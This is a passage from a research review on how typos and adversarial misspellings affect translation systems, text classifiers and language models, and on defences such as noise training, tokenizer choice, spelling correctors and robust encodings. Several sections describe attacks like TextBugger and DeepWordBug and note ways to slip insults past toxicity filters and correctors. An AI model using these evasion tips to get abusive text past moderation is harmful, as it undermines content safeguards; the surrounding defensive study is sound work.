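$$q\,L(f(x),\,y) + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{n \sim N}\big[L(f(n(x)),\,y)\big]$$

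where $L$ is again the model's error and $n$ an alteration from the distribution $N$. Nobody marks the wrong words or supplies the correct spelling. The model learns to see through a misspelling only as far as this helps it produce the right output. The studies differ mainly in $q$ and $N$, and these choices seem to account for much of the difference in their results.

Heigold and colleagues trained their finished German-to-English systems further on a mixture of 50% clean sentences, 20% with swaps, 20% with flips and 10% scrambled. The table gives the resulting BLEU scores, with the change from the clean-trained versions in brackets.

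| Test text | BPE model | Character model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30.4 (−1.2) | 30.6 (−0.1) |
| Swaps at 5% | 25.0 (+5.2) | 29.2 (+4.2) |
| Flips at 5% | 22.5 (+6.4) | 27.1 (+5.4) |
| Every word scrambled | 9.4 (+5.8) | 20.0 (+14.6) |

After training on noisy text, the character model translates text with swaps almost as well as clean text. Its score on scrambled text rises from 5.4 to 20.0, with almost no loss elsewhere. The BPE model gains slightly more on swaps and flips, but only reaches about the level the character model had without noise training. The choice of input units limits how much training can help on scrambled text, because a model that receives letters can learn to rely less on their order, while BPE turns each new scramble into a different set of fragments.

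Training taggers on noisy text brought their accuracy on the same kind of noise back up from about 80% to above 90%. German taggers trained with 10%, 20% or 30% flips did about equally well. Heigold and colleagues conclude that a mismatch in the kind of error can do more harm than a mismatch in its frequency.

### Which errors prepare a model for which others

Belinkov and Bisk tested this more systematically. They replaced the whole training set with a misspelled copy of the same size, so their models received no sentences that they had deliberately left clean. They made one fixed copy for each kind of noise. For mixed training, they picked a kind of noise at random for each sentence. These are the BLEU scores of their French charCNN models:

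| Training text | Clean | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard slip | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Full scramble | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard slip | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Last three mixed | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

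A model trained on text with swapped letters translates such text as well as a model trained on clean text translates clean text. One swap per word therefore removes almost no information needed for translation, and the clean-trained model fails on swapped text because of what it has learned.

Training on full scrambles also prepares a model for swaps, but the reverse is not true. Very little else carries over, so scrambling, keyboard slips and human errors each require their own training. Training on one can even increase the damage from another. The clean-trained model scores 8.26 on keyboard slips, while the model trained on full scrambles scores 3.11. A developer who tested only the kind of noise used in training would miss this.

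Whether training on one kind of noise helps with another also depends on the task. In the tagging experiments of Heigold and colleagues, training on flips also improved accuracy on swapped and scrambled text, while training on swaps raised accuracy on scrambled text by about 10 points but slightly lowered it on flips. In translation, training on keyboard slips did not help with swaps. A tagger can probably learn to rely more on the neighbouring words whatever the type of noise, but a translation system has to identify the damaged word itself.

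The mixed model is the only one in the table that performs adequately on every test. It averages 35.70 over the six tests that Belinkov and Bisk ran (the five in the table and one with scrambled inner letters), compared with 15.03 for the clean-trained model. However, half of these tests reorder letters, so the average favours any model trained on scrambles. A model trained only on full scrambles and keyboard slips averages 35.51 but scores only 18.71 on human errors.

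The mixed system also translated some of the scrambled internet text about Cambridge University correctly. Its output included the point that, according to a study, something about the letters in a word doesn't matter, but it translated "order" as "technology".

### The cost on clean text

The mixed model scores 36.97 on clean French, 5.6 points less than the clean-trained model. The loss is 3.5 points for German and 4.7 for Czech. The character model of Heigold and colleagues lost only 0.1, possibly because half of its training sentences were clean.

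Several of the French results fit this explanation. The model trained on swaps does worse on clean text than on swapped text, as if correct spellings had become unfamiliar. Every word of four or more letters in its training text contained a swap. A model trained on scrambled inner letters scored 42.46 on clean text, losing almost nothing, although its training text was more heavily damaged. Random scrambling leaves some four- and five-letter words intact, so its training text still contained some of their correct spellings. The German scores show the same pattern, but the Czech scores do not.

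Training on human errors causes the largest loss on clean text, 13.8 points, although these errors altered only 40% of the French training words. Belinkov and Bisk replaced those words every time they appeared, so the model hardly ever saw the correct spellings. Some French errors also confuse two real words. If the training text always has "a" (has) where the writer meant "à" (to), a model may learn the wrong meaning for a correctly spelled word.

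The retained clean sentences may not explain the difference, because the two studies used different networks and languages, and the noise in the first was much milder. Heigold and colleagues also started from systems already trained to translate clean text. Their BPE model lost 1.2 points with the same share of clean sentences, so keeping clean text does not always prevent a loss.

Later results are mixed. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* compares models trained at four noise levels, from 0% to 100%. For models trained at the two highest levels, noisy test text lowered scores by an average of only 6%, but these models did worse on clean manuscripts. *PiDA* (2026), which trains a Vietnamese translation model to tolerate speech recognition errors, reports that the model maintained its quality on clean text even though this training included no clean sentence pairs. Like the systems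 of Heigold and colleagues, that model had already learned to translate, so earlier training on clean text may be enough if the later noise is suitable. Settling this would require training the same network several times and varying only the share of clean sentences.

### How a network learns to ignore letter order

charCNN's filters detect letters in a particular order, so it is surprising that the model can learn to translate fully scrambled words. The meanChar model ignores order by averaging a word's letters, and it scores 34.26 on scrambled French without any noise training. After training on scrambled words, charCNN scores 39.73 on scrambled French and still scores 39.53 on clean text. On scrambled Czech, charCNN scores 23.47 with this training, compared with 3.73 for meanChar. Training charCNN on scrambled words thus works better than using a model that cannot represent letter order,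 possibly because a thousand filters preserve more information about a word's letters than a single average does.

Noise training also gave erratic results with meanChar. A French meanChar model trained on keyboard slips and human errors scored 31.30 on clean text. When Belinkov and Bisk added scrambled sentences to the mixture, which are equivalent to clean ones for this model, the score fell to 3.10. Adding clean sentences should not cause such a drop, so the training probably failed for some other reason.

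This also casts doubt on their suggestion that meanChar does badly in Czech because the language has complex word forms. Mixing keyboard slips into the training text raised meanChar's score on clean Czech from 3.73 to 9.97, so poor training may be part of the problem there too. But even the higher score is far below charCNN's 25.99, and word endings may well explain the rest of the gap.

To find out how charCNN adapts, Belinkov and Bisk examined the weights of its filters. The network represents each character by 25 numbers, and each filter has a separate weight for each of these numbers at each of its six positions. If a filter has the same weights at every position, it simply adds up the letters in its window, and their order makes no difference. If the weights vary, the filter responds to a particular sequence. For each of the 25 numbers $d$, they calculated

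$$V_d = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{k=1}^{1000} \operatorname{Var}\big(w_{k,d,1}, \dots, w_{k,d,6}\big)$$

where $w_{k,d,j}$ is the weight of filter $k$ at position $j$. A low $V_d$ means that the weights are nearly the same across positions.

The values were by far the lowest after training on full scrambles, which in effect made the network something like meanChar. They were high after training on keyboard slips or human errors, and in between after mixed training.

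Belinkov and Bisk suspect that some filters in the mixed model ignore order while others detect sequences. This is plausible, but an average over all 1,000 filters cannot confirm it, because the average would also be intermediate if every filter had become somewhat less sensitive to order. Comparing the variances of individual filters would distinguish the two cases. Variance also shrinks when all of a filter's weights shrink, so the comparison would be more convincing if it corrected for the overall size of the weights.

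### Artificial training errors and human mistakes

Developers usually have far more clean text than recorded misspellings, so it matters whether training on artificial errors helps a model handle human ones. In Belinkov and Bisk's experiments, it barely helped. Training charCNN on fully scrambled words and keyboard typos raised its score on human errors from 17.42 to 18.71 in French and from 14.02 to 15.59 in German, but lowered it from 10.20 to 8.72 in Czech.

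Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, found much larger gains on the same kind of test. They left 60% of the training words clean and divided the rest equally among four random edits: deleting a letter, inserting one, replacing one or swapping two. They used recorded human errors only for testing. When they inserted as many of these errors as they could, altering 39% of the German words, the clean-trained model scored 12.49 and the noise-trained model 23.34, recovering half of the loss caused by the errors. The score rose from 11.48 to 19.43 in French and from 16.64 to 18.91 in Czech. On clean text, no score changed by more than 0.7 points.

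The types of edit probably explain most of the disagreement. Swaps, scrambles and keyboard slips preserve a word's length, but many human errors change it. Omissions made up 32% of the German errors that Belinkov and Bisk inspected. Some of the errors they classed as errors of sound also leave out a letter, such as "gekrigt" for "gekriegt", so deletions made up more than 32% of the sample.

Karpukhin and colleagues tested each edit's contribution by training with that edit alone and with only the other three. The table gives the German BLEU scores on text with as many human errors as possible. For comparison, the score was 12.49 without training noise and 23.34 with all four edits.

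| Edit | Only this edit | The other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Replacement | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Without deletions, most of the benefit disappears, leaving a gain of about 2.5 points, close to the 1.6 points that scrambles and keyboard slips achieved in the earlier study. Swaps, which all four of the original studies used, add almost nothing once the other three edits are present. The columns aren't quite comparable, because the training text for a single edit had noise in only 10% of its words instead of 40%. Replacements did not help alone but were useful in the mixture, so testing edits one at a time would have been a poor way to choose them.

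Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions change the distances between letters, so the character filters must learn to handle letters in unexpected positions. A simpler possibility is that deletions help because people often leave letters out.

The studies also differ in other ways. The original study altered nearly every word it could and reused one fixed noisy copy of the training text, whereas Karpukhin and colleagues generated new errors on each pass, which makes a model less likely to memorise particular misspellings. The later study also used a transformer, though with a similar character CNN at its input. Its results without deletions come from the same transformer and training method, so the choice of edits looks like the most important difference.

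Belinkov and Bisk got their best scores on human errors by training on human errors, but these scores are probably too optimistic because they drew the training and test errors from the same tables. The German table contains only about 3,400 misspellings. About 37% of the 4 million training words had an entry, so each misspelling appeared in training more than 400 times on average. The model could have learned them as additional vocabulary without getting better at handling misspellings outside the table. Belinkov and Bisk checked that the overlap did not reduce the share of unseen words in the test text, but the model may still have memorised the errors. A stricter test would divide each table into separate training and test errors.

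Even suitable noise training helps little where errors are rare. When 2.4% of the German words contained human errors, noise training raised the score of Karpukhin and colleagues' model by only 0.2 points, and at a similar error rate in Czech it lowered the score slightly. Their method also made no clear difference on Reddit posts, where the score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French-to-English translation and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English-to-French. Such posts contain few misspellings, and many of their unusual forms, such as "catho" for "catholique", are too far from the standard spelling for mild random noise to produce.

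### Classifiers trained on attacked texts

To defend a classifier against an attack, researchers can use the attack itself to generate noisy training text. Gao and colleagues used DeepWordBug to generate 20,000 altered texts, then trained their model for ten more rounds on these and the originals. Its accuracy on attacked text rose from about 12% to 62%, while its accuracy on normal text fell slightly.

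A word-based classifier cannot learn to recognize the misspelled words, because it receives the same unknown token for nearly all of them. As Heigold and colleagues point out, training such a model on noisy text amounts to training it with words missing. The model can learn to treat the unknown token as neutral and to make better use of the remaining words. The 62% is therefore a rough indication of how much evidence remains in a text after an attack removes the most informative words.

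Li and colleagues added 2,000 texts altered by TextBugger to each of their training sets. The retrained classifiers mislabelled between 11% and 28% of the attacked texts, whereas TextBugger's original success rates were between 80% and 95%. Changes in accuracy on clean text ranged from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 2.6. The table compares the retrained classifiers' errors on attacked and clean text.

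| Texts and classifier | Attacked texts mislabelled | Clean texts mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, logistic regression | 28.0% | 16.5% |
| IMDB, CNN | 15.7% | 14.7% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 11.6% | 11.4% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, logistic regression | 23.6% | 23.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, CNN | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, LSTM | 16.5% | 21.5% |
| Wikipedia comments, logistic regression | 27.6% | 13.3% |
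| Wikipedia comments, CNN | 15.4% | 8.9% |
| Wikipedia comments, LSTM | 11.0% | 7.7% |

In five of the nine cases, the classifier makes about as many errors on clean text as on attacked text, or more. At face value, the retraining has removed the attack's effect entirely. But these texts were the product of a search against the old classifier, and a real attacker would search against the new one. Let $x'_{\text{old}}$ be the altered text that did the most harm to the old model. For the new model $f_{\text{new}}$,

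$$\max_{x' :\, d(x, x') \le k} L(f_{\text{new}}(x'),\, y) \;\ge\; L(f_{\text{new}}(x'_{\text{old}}),\, y)$$

because the old text is only one of the many that the attacker could submit. The test therefore gives a lower limit for the damage, and the true figure could be much higher. If the classifier no longer relies on "terrible", TextBugger can find out which word it relies on now.

The transfer tests showed that TextBugger's texts also lose much of their effect against any other model, even one without special training. On IMDB, texts that had fooled the LSTM fooled the ordinary CNN in only 23.8% of cases and the logistic regression in 28.8%. Much of the LSTM's fall from 86.7% to 11.6% might therefore have occurred without any attacked texts in its training set. A useful control would be the same LSTM retrained on clean text alone.

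Gao and colleagues also seem to have tested on texts made to fool the original model, but their result is somewhat stronger evidence of an improvement. Other versions of their LSTM reached at most about 50% accuracy on such texts, so 62% is higher than we would expect from changing the model alone.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training requires knowing the attack and having enough examples of it, which attackers do not normally provide. An attacker can also change the mixture of edits. The same weakness appeared in translation, where training on one kind of noise did little to protect against the others.

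### Newer ways to train on noise

More recent methods are designed to make training errors resemble those a system will encounter in use. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes a simple generator that places an empty symbol before each letter and after the last one, so that "menu" becomes "_m_e_n_u_". It then replaces a few characters in this string according to a table of probabilities. Replacing an empty symbol with a letter makes an insertion, replacing a letter with an empty symbol makes a deletion, and replacing one letter with another makes a substitution. If the probabilities come from real errors, the generator produces common mistakes more often than rare ones. The survey also covers a training method in which the model has to write the correct spelling of the damaged word after its translation.

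Training noise can be very light. *Improving Language and Modality Transfer in Translation by Character-level Modeling* (2025) adds noise to each source sentence with a probability of 12.5%. In the sentences selected, it deletes, replaces or inserts characters at a rate of 0.25% each, so a noisy sentence of 100 characters contains less than one error on average. These rates imitate a speech recogniser's mistakes. The noise is only one part of the training, so the system's overall quality does not show how much the noise contributes.

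Replacing words with similar-sounding ones seems promising, since many of the German errors followed pronunciation. *PiDA* does this, and when mixed with clean text it was the only method in its comparison that improved translation of clean text and of the output from both speech recognisers. Errors generated by a language model brought no significant gain in BLEU. Simple random substitutions did surprisingly well, scoring about 27.5 with one recogniser, the same as a mixture of clean text and real recognition errors. This is consistent with Karpukhin and colleagues' conclusion that artificial noise need not match real noise exactly.

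Large language models are trained on text that already contains many typos. Zhao and colleagues found, however, that later instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, improves results on clean input but may make the model more vulnerable to typos. If the tuning examples are mostly well spelled, this would resemble the reverse of the swap-trained model's problem.

Lee and Lee leave the language model unchanged and build on their classifier, which recognises misspelled Korean questions from hidden states. If a question is probably misspelled, the model reasons step by step before answering; otherwise it answers directly. This produced about 37% less text than reasoning step by step on every question and kept much of the improvement on misspelled ones. Warning the model that the question might contain typos had little effect on the examination questions, and on mathematics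 problems it cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on clean text from 34.0% to 18.0%.

Step-by-step reasoning is only a partial remedy for typos. It also improved the answers to clean questions, and with it the gap between clean questions and those with swapped letters widened in three of the four models. To isolate the value of the detector, Lee and Lee used only questions that all four models had answered correctly when clean, and compared their method with one that picked the same number of questions at random. Their method did up to 2.3 percentage points better at the highest typo rate and made almost no difference at the lowest.

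### Changing the tokenizer instead

A different approach is to choose input units that a typo disturbs less. Comparing existing language models reveals little about how well this works, because the models differ in many other ways. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. They tested the models on simple questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, which native speakers had altered in realistic ways, for example by typing Turkish on an English keyboard.

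Two unusual tokenizers, ByT5 and TokenMonster, were substantially more robust than the standard ones. ByT5 uses single bytes, and TokenMonster looks ahead in the text before splitting it. ByT5's result is more notable because its model was trained on much less text. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5 but 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's tokenizer.

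Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than the number of parameters or the length of training. This may not hold for all models. They trained theirs on web text selected for quality, which presumably contains fewer typos than raw web text, so the models had less chance to learn common misspellings. GPT-3.5's lead over Tower in translation, despite similar fragmentation, also suggests that something besides the tokenizer affects robustness.

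*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) tests the same models on tasks that require knowledge of how words are written. The byte-level ByT5 version led on two groups of these tasks but not overall.

*Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) reduces the computation needed for long byte sequences by using a small network to combine the bytes of each word into one vector, which a larger network then processes. This design is much like charCNN's. When 10% of the characters in each word were reordered, replaced or deleted, the model lost significantly less accuracy than one with an ordinary tokenizer. When the whole question was written in capitals, the ordinary model lost three times as much accuracy as the hierarchical one.

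*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps an ordinary tokenizer but builds each token's vector from its bytes, so that tokens with similar spellings have similar vectors. A typo still splits a word into the same wrong pieces, but their vectors are now closer to those of the original word. In a small test with 110 pairs of prompts, this made the model's predictions more stable under typos. The test covered a single training run of a 124-million-parameter model, so the evidence is preliminary.

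## Correcting the spelling before the model reads it

Noise training and new tokenizers both change the model. A spelling corrector leaves the model alone and changes the text instead. If $W$ is the corrector and $f$ the finished model, the answer to a text $x$ is

$$f(W(x))$$

The same corrector can work with a translator, a sentiment classifier and a toxicity filter. Customers of an online service can use a corrector even though they cannot retrain the service's model.

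A corrector can fail by leaving an error in place or by picking the wrong word. Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, ran several correctors on the scrambled internet text about Cambridge University and found both failures. One commercial spell checker left "rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" unchanged. Enchant, a free spell checker, turned it into "searcher at Brigade Nerviness". Another commercial product changed "iprmoetnt" to "impotent". A wrong word is arguably worse than an uncorrected error, because it is correctly spelled and nothing later in the system will flag it.

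### Ready-made spell checkers

Belinkov and Bisk tested spelling correction on Google Translate. They inserted recorded human errors into the source texts, ran Google's spell checker and accepted its first suggestion for every error it detected. The table gives the BLEU scores.

| Source language | Clean | Human errors | Errors after spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
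| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spell checking recovered about 18% of the loss in French and 32% in German, but made the Czech translations slightly worse. Czech words change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so the checker often offered a long list of possible forms, whereas in French and German it often offered only one. The first form on a long list may well have the wrong ending, which gives the translation model a real word in the wrong grammatical role. Belinkov and Bisk conclude that choosing the correct form would probably take a rich model of the grammar. A checker that only looks for unknown words would also miss the many French errors that are real words in the wrong place.

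Nobody had chosen these errors to get past a corrector. Gao and colleagues did use an attack, DeepWordBug, but they applied the corrector only after it had finished altering the texts. They ran the altered texts through a small Python package called autocorrect before passing them to a word-based LSTM. On clean text, the LSTM chose the right one of four classes 88.5% of the time, while guessing would be right 25% of the time.

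| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy without corrector | Accuracy with corrector |
|---|---|---|
| One letter inserted | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| One swap | 14.8% | 77.3% |
| One letter replaced | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| One letter deleted | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| Two letters replaced | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Two letters deleted | 14.3% | 33.7% |

The kind of edit matters a great deal when a corrector is used, but hardly at all otherwise. An insertion keeps all the original letters and makes the word longer, so few other words are close to the result. For example, "tezam" is almost certainly "team". A deletion removes information and makes the word shorter, so "tem" could be "team", "term", "them" or "item". An attacker who expects a corrector can therefore remove most of its benefit by deleting a second letter, though this also makes the text harder for people to read.

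Gao and colleagues raise two practical objections. Their corrector could not process texts in batches, which made it slow on large volumes. It also erases misspellings, which can be evidence of bad intent, so a spam filter that receives only corrected text loses that clue. An operator could avoid this by giving the classifier both the original and corrected text, or just the number of corrections.

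Li and colleagues used a stronger corrector, a Microsoft service that takes a word's context into account. The table shows attack success rates before and after correction.

| Texts and system | TextBugger before | TextBugger after | DeepWordBug before | DeepWordBug after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Google | 70.1% | 22.2% | 43.6% | 15.9% |
| IMDB, IBM | 97.1% | 27.1% | 34.5% | 12.2% |
| IMDB, Microsoft | 100.0% | 32.2% | 56.3% | 15.9% |
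| IMDB, Amazon | 100.0% | 20.8% | 68.1% | 9.8% |
| IMDB, fastText | 85.4% | 21.1% | 67.0% | 13.6% |
| Comments, Perspective | 60.1% | 35.6% | 33.5% | 16.5% |
| Comments, IBM | 61.8% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| Comments, fastText | 58.2% | 29.0% | 31.8% | 13.9% |
| Comments, ParallelDots | 82.1% | 40.3% | 79.3% | 35.1% |
| Comments, Aylien | 68.4% | 42.7% | 53.1% | 30.4% |

On film reviews, spelling correction cut TextBugger's success rate to between a fifth and a third of its original level. This is partly because TextBugger stops editing as soon as the label changes, so undoing one or two edits can restore the original label.

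Correction helped less with toxic comments. TextBugger kept about 60% of its success rate against Perspective and Aylien. Li and colleagues report that the checker corrected fewer than 40% of the swaps in the comments aimed at these two services. A commercial checker may also omit swear words from its suggestions, and would then leave a disguised insult unchanged or replace it with something harmless.

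Whole-word replacements were the hardest edits to undo, as expected, since most of them are correctly spelled words. The checker corrected less than 10% of them. Inserted spaces were the easiest edits to correct in the reviews, and deleted letters were the easiest in the comments, although Gao and colleagues' corrector had handled single deletions less successfully than any other one-letter edit. Context probably helps most when a letter is missing.

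Li and colleagues also appear to have corrected finished attack texts, so their figures overstate the protection a built-in checker would provide. If a service corrected every text before classifying it, TextBugger's queries would return the classifier's confidence in the corrected text. The attack would then favor edits that survive correction, even if the attacker did not know about the checker. DeepWordBug could not adapt, because it misspells words without testing the result. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could use more word replacements, but they did not test this.

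### Networks that recognise damaged words

Ordinary spell checkers probably look for words at a small edit distance, which suits typing slips better than heavy scrambling. Sakaguchi and colleagues built a corrector around the claim in the internet text. It represents the $n$th word of a sentence by three lists of numbers,

$$x_n = \begin{bmatrix} b_n \\ i_n \\ e_n \end{bmatrix}$$

where $b_n$ marks the first letter, $e_n$ marks the last, and $i_n$ counts the letters in between without recording their order. "University" and "Uinervtisy" both have U at the start, y at the end, two i's and one each of e, n, r, s, t and v in the middle, so their vectors are identical. An LSTM takes these vectors in sequence and predicts the correct word at each step from a vocabulary of 10,000. It needs the context to separate pairs such as "salt" and "slat", which also share a vector.

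The table shows the percentage of words that each system corrected in 50 sentences. Every word longer than three letters had an error between its first and last letters.

| Corrector | Scrambled | One letter deleted | One letter inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character CNN | 16.2% | 19.8% | 35.5% |
| Enchant | 57.6% | 35.4% | 89.6% |
| Commercial A | 54.8% | 60.2% | 93.5% |
| Commercial B | 54.3% | 71.7% | 73.5% |
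| Semi-character network | 99.4% | 85.6% | 97.0% |

The near-perfect score on scrambled words follows almost directly from the encoding, since these scrambles do not change the encoded input. The results for the other two errors are more informative. Deletion is again the hardest to correct, because it can produce a real word, as when "place" becomes "pace", or leave several possible originals, as with "mss", which could be "mess", "mass" or "miss". The character CNN's poor result is surprising, because Belinkov and Bisk later trained a similar network to translate fully scrambled words. The result may be due more to the CNN's training than to its design.

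A version of this corrector with only 50 LSTM units still corrected 98.5% of scrambled words, and its file was about 2 megabytes. The slowness that Gao and colleagues complained of is therefore not inherent in the method.

Pruthi and colleagues point out that Sakaguchi and colleagues tested only words in the network's vocabulary. Real texts contain names and rare words, for which the network often predicts the unknown token. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways to handle these words: leave them unchanged, pass them to a second network trained on a larger set of reviews, or replace them with the neutral word "a". They trained the networks on swaps, deletions, insertions and keyboard slips, then used them to correct one-sentence film reviews before a BERT model classified them. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

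| Defence | No attack | One edit per review | Two edits per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on attacked texts | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ready-made spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Network, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Network with second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Network with neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

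This is a harder test than the ones by Gao and colleagues and Li and colleagues, because the attack appears to have searched for edits that fooled the classifier and corrector together. Training on attacked texts had seemed very effective in Li and colleagues' experiments, but it barely helped here. Pruthi and colleagues kept generating new attacks against the retrained model, and it failed on misspellings of words that had not appeared in that training.

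Still, the attack could not change the first and last letters, which the network relies on most. With the neutral word, accuracy was 88.3% both with and without a swap attack, because swapping inner letters does not change the network's input. Someone trying to evade a real filter could just as easily swap the first two letters and type "tsupid".

The most accurate corrector was not the best defence. With the second network, 6.9% of words were wrong after correction, compared with 10.6% with the neutral word, yet the neutral word protected BERT better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by what they call sensitivity. If an attacker can make $n$ altered versions of a sentence, and the classifier receives $u$ different inputs after correction, the sensitivity is the average of

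$$\frac{u}{n}$$

For BERT, the share of misspellings that reached the model as distinct inputs was 30.3% when unknown words stayed unchanged, 14.7% with the second network and 11.3% with the neutral word. Trying more misspellings gains the attacker little when every failed correction produces the same harmless word.

Replacing unknown words with a neutral word can lower accuracy on clean text. In a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning, it lowered BERT's accuracy without an attack from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the corrector also replaced correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words unchanged did not lower accuracy on clean text, and BERT still scored 81.5% under two edits, one point less than with the neutral word. The test had only 200 examples, so a one-point difference means little. For texts with many names, leaving unknown words unchanged looks like the better choice.

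### One symbol for similar spellings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) takes the idea of fewer inputs further. "Aut" could be a typo for "at" or "aunt". The method can give all three the same symbol instead of guessing which word the writer meant, so an ordinary classifier trained on the symbols gets the same input in each case.

Merging every pair of words that could produce the same typo goes too far. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but both are linked to other words that do, so they end up with the same symbol. Jones and colleagues therefore look for a grouping $C$ of the vocabulary that balances two aims:

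$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\,\text{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}(C)$$

Stability (Stab) is high when all the typos of a word lead to the same symbol, and fidelity (Fid) is high when different words keep different symbols. Both give more weight to frequent words. From their definition of fidelity, it follows that merging two words with frequencies $p$ and $q$ lowers it by

$$\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

The penalty for merging two words that each make up 1% of the text is about 50 times the penalty for merging one of them with a word that makes up 0.01%, so the method tends to group a rare word with a frequent one. During training, the classifier learns to treat their shared symbol much like the frequent word, so the loss of accuracy on clean text falls mainly on sentences with rare words. For example, if "at" and "abet" share a symbol, the classifier is more likely to misclassify a sentence about abetting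 a crime.

Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one edit in every word, which allows an enormous number of altered sentences. But these reduce to so few sequences of symbols that the classifier can be run on all of them. On average over six language tasks, BERT classified every possible version correctly for 71.3% of the sentences. Its accuracy on clean text must be at least as high, since the original sentence is one of those versions. With the corrector of Pruthi and colleagues, BERT scored 35.3% against a simple search for harmful typos, and a more thorough search could only lower this. The corrector had done much better in Pruthi and colleagues' tests, where the attacker could make only one or two edits per sentence.

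The 71.3% is a guarantee rather than the result of an attack that may have missed some damaging edits. But it covers only one edit per word, so it may not apply when an attacker deletes two letters from a word, splits a word with a space or substitutes a related word.

### Language models as correctors

Large language models already interpret many misspellings correctly, so a separate corrector helps them less. GPT-3.5, for example, lost so little translation quality to swapped letters that a corrector could easily reduce quality by as much if it miscorrected a few names.

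A correction step can help more when the noise is heavy, as in the mathematics problems that Zhuo and colleagues filled with invisible characters. The table shows the percentage of these problems that Qwen3-30B solved with and without a prompt to rewrite each problem cleanly first. It solved 94.1% when there was no noise.

| Invisible characters after each character | No instruction | Instruction to remove noise | One worked example |
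|---|---|---|---|
| One | 43.4% | 66.0% | 78.8% |
| Two | 4.7% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| Three | 2.6% | 3.1% | 8.5% |

The instruction to write out the text helps little when there are two or three noise characters for every real one, because a model can only write out what it has recognised.

With one noise character, the instruction raised the share of answers that included an accurate clean version of the problem from 22.4% to 82.2%, but the share of those problems that Qwen solved fell from 93% to 76%. This suggests that, without the instruction, Qwen had mostly rewritten the easier problems. Oddly, though, Qwen solved accurately rewritten problems much less often than problems that were clean from the start. The noisy text remained in the prompt and may have continued to interfere. Or some of the rewritten problems may have contained unnoticed mistakes, since Qwen itself helped judge their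 accuracy.

If the noisy prompt is the cause, a separate corrector that passes on only the clean text should do better than instructing the same model to correct the text. Zhuo and colleagues did not compare the two. Their noise consists of inserted invisible characters, which a short program can delete without a language model. Deleted letters and disguised insults cannot be fixed so simply, and results on invisible characters do not show how well a language model would correct them.
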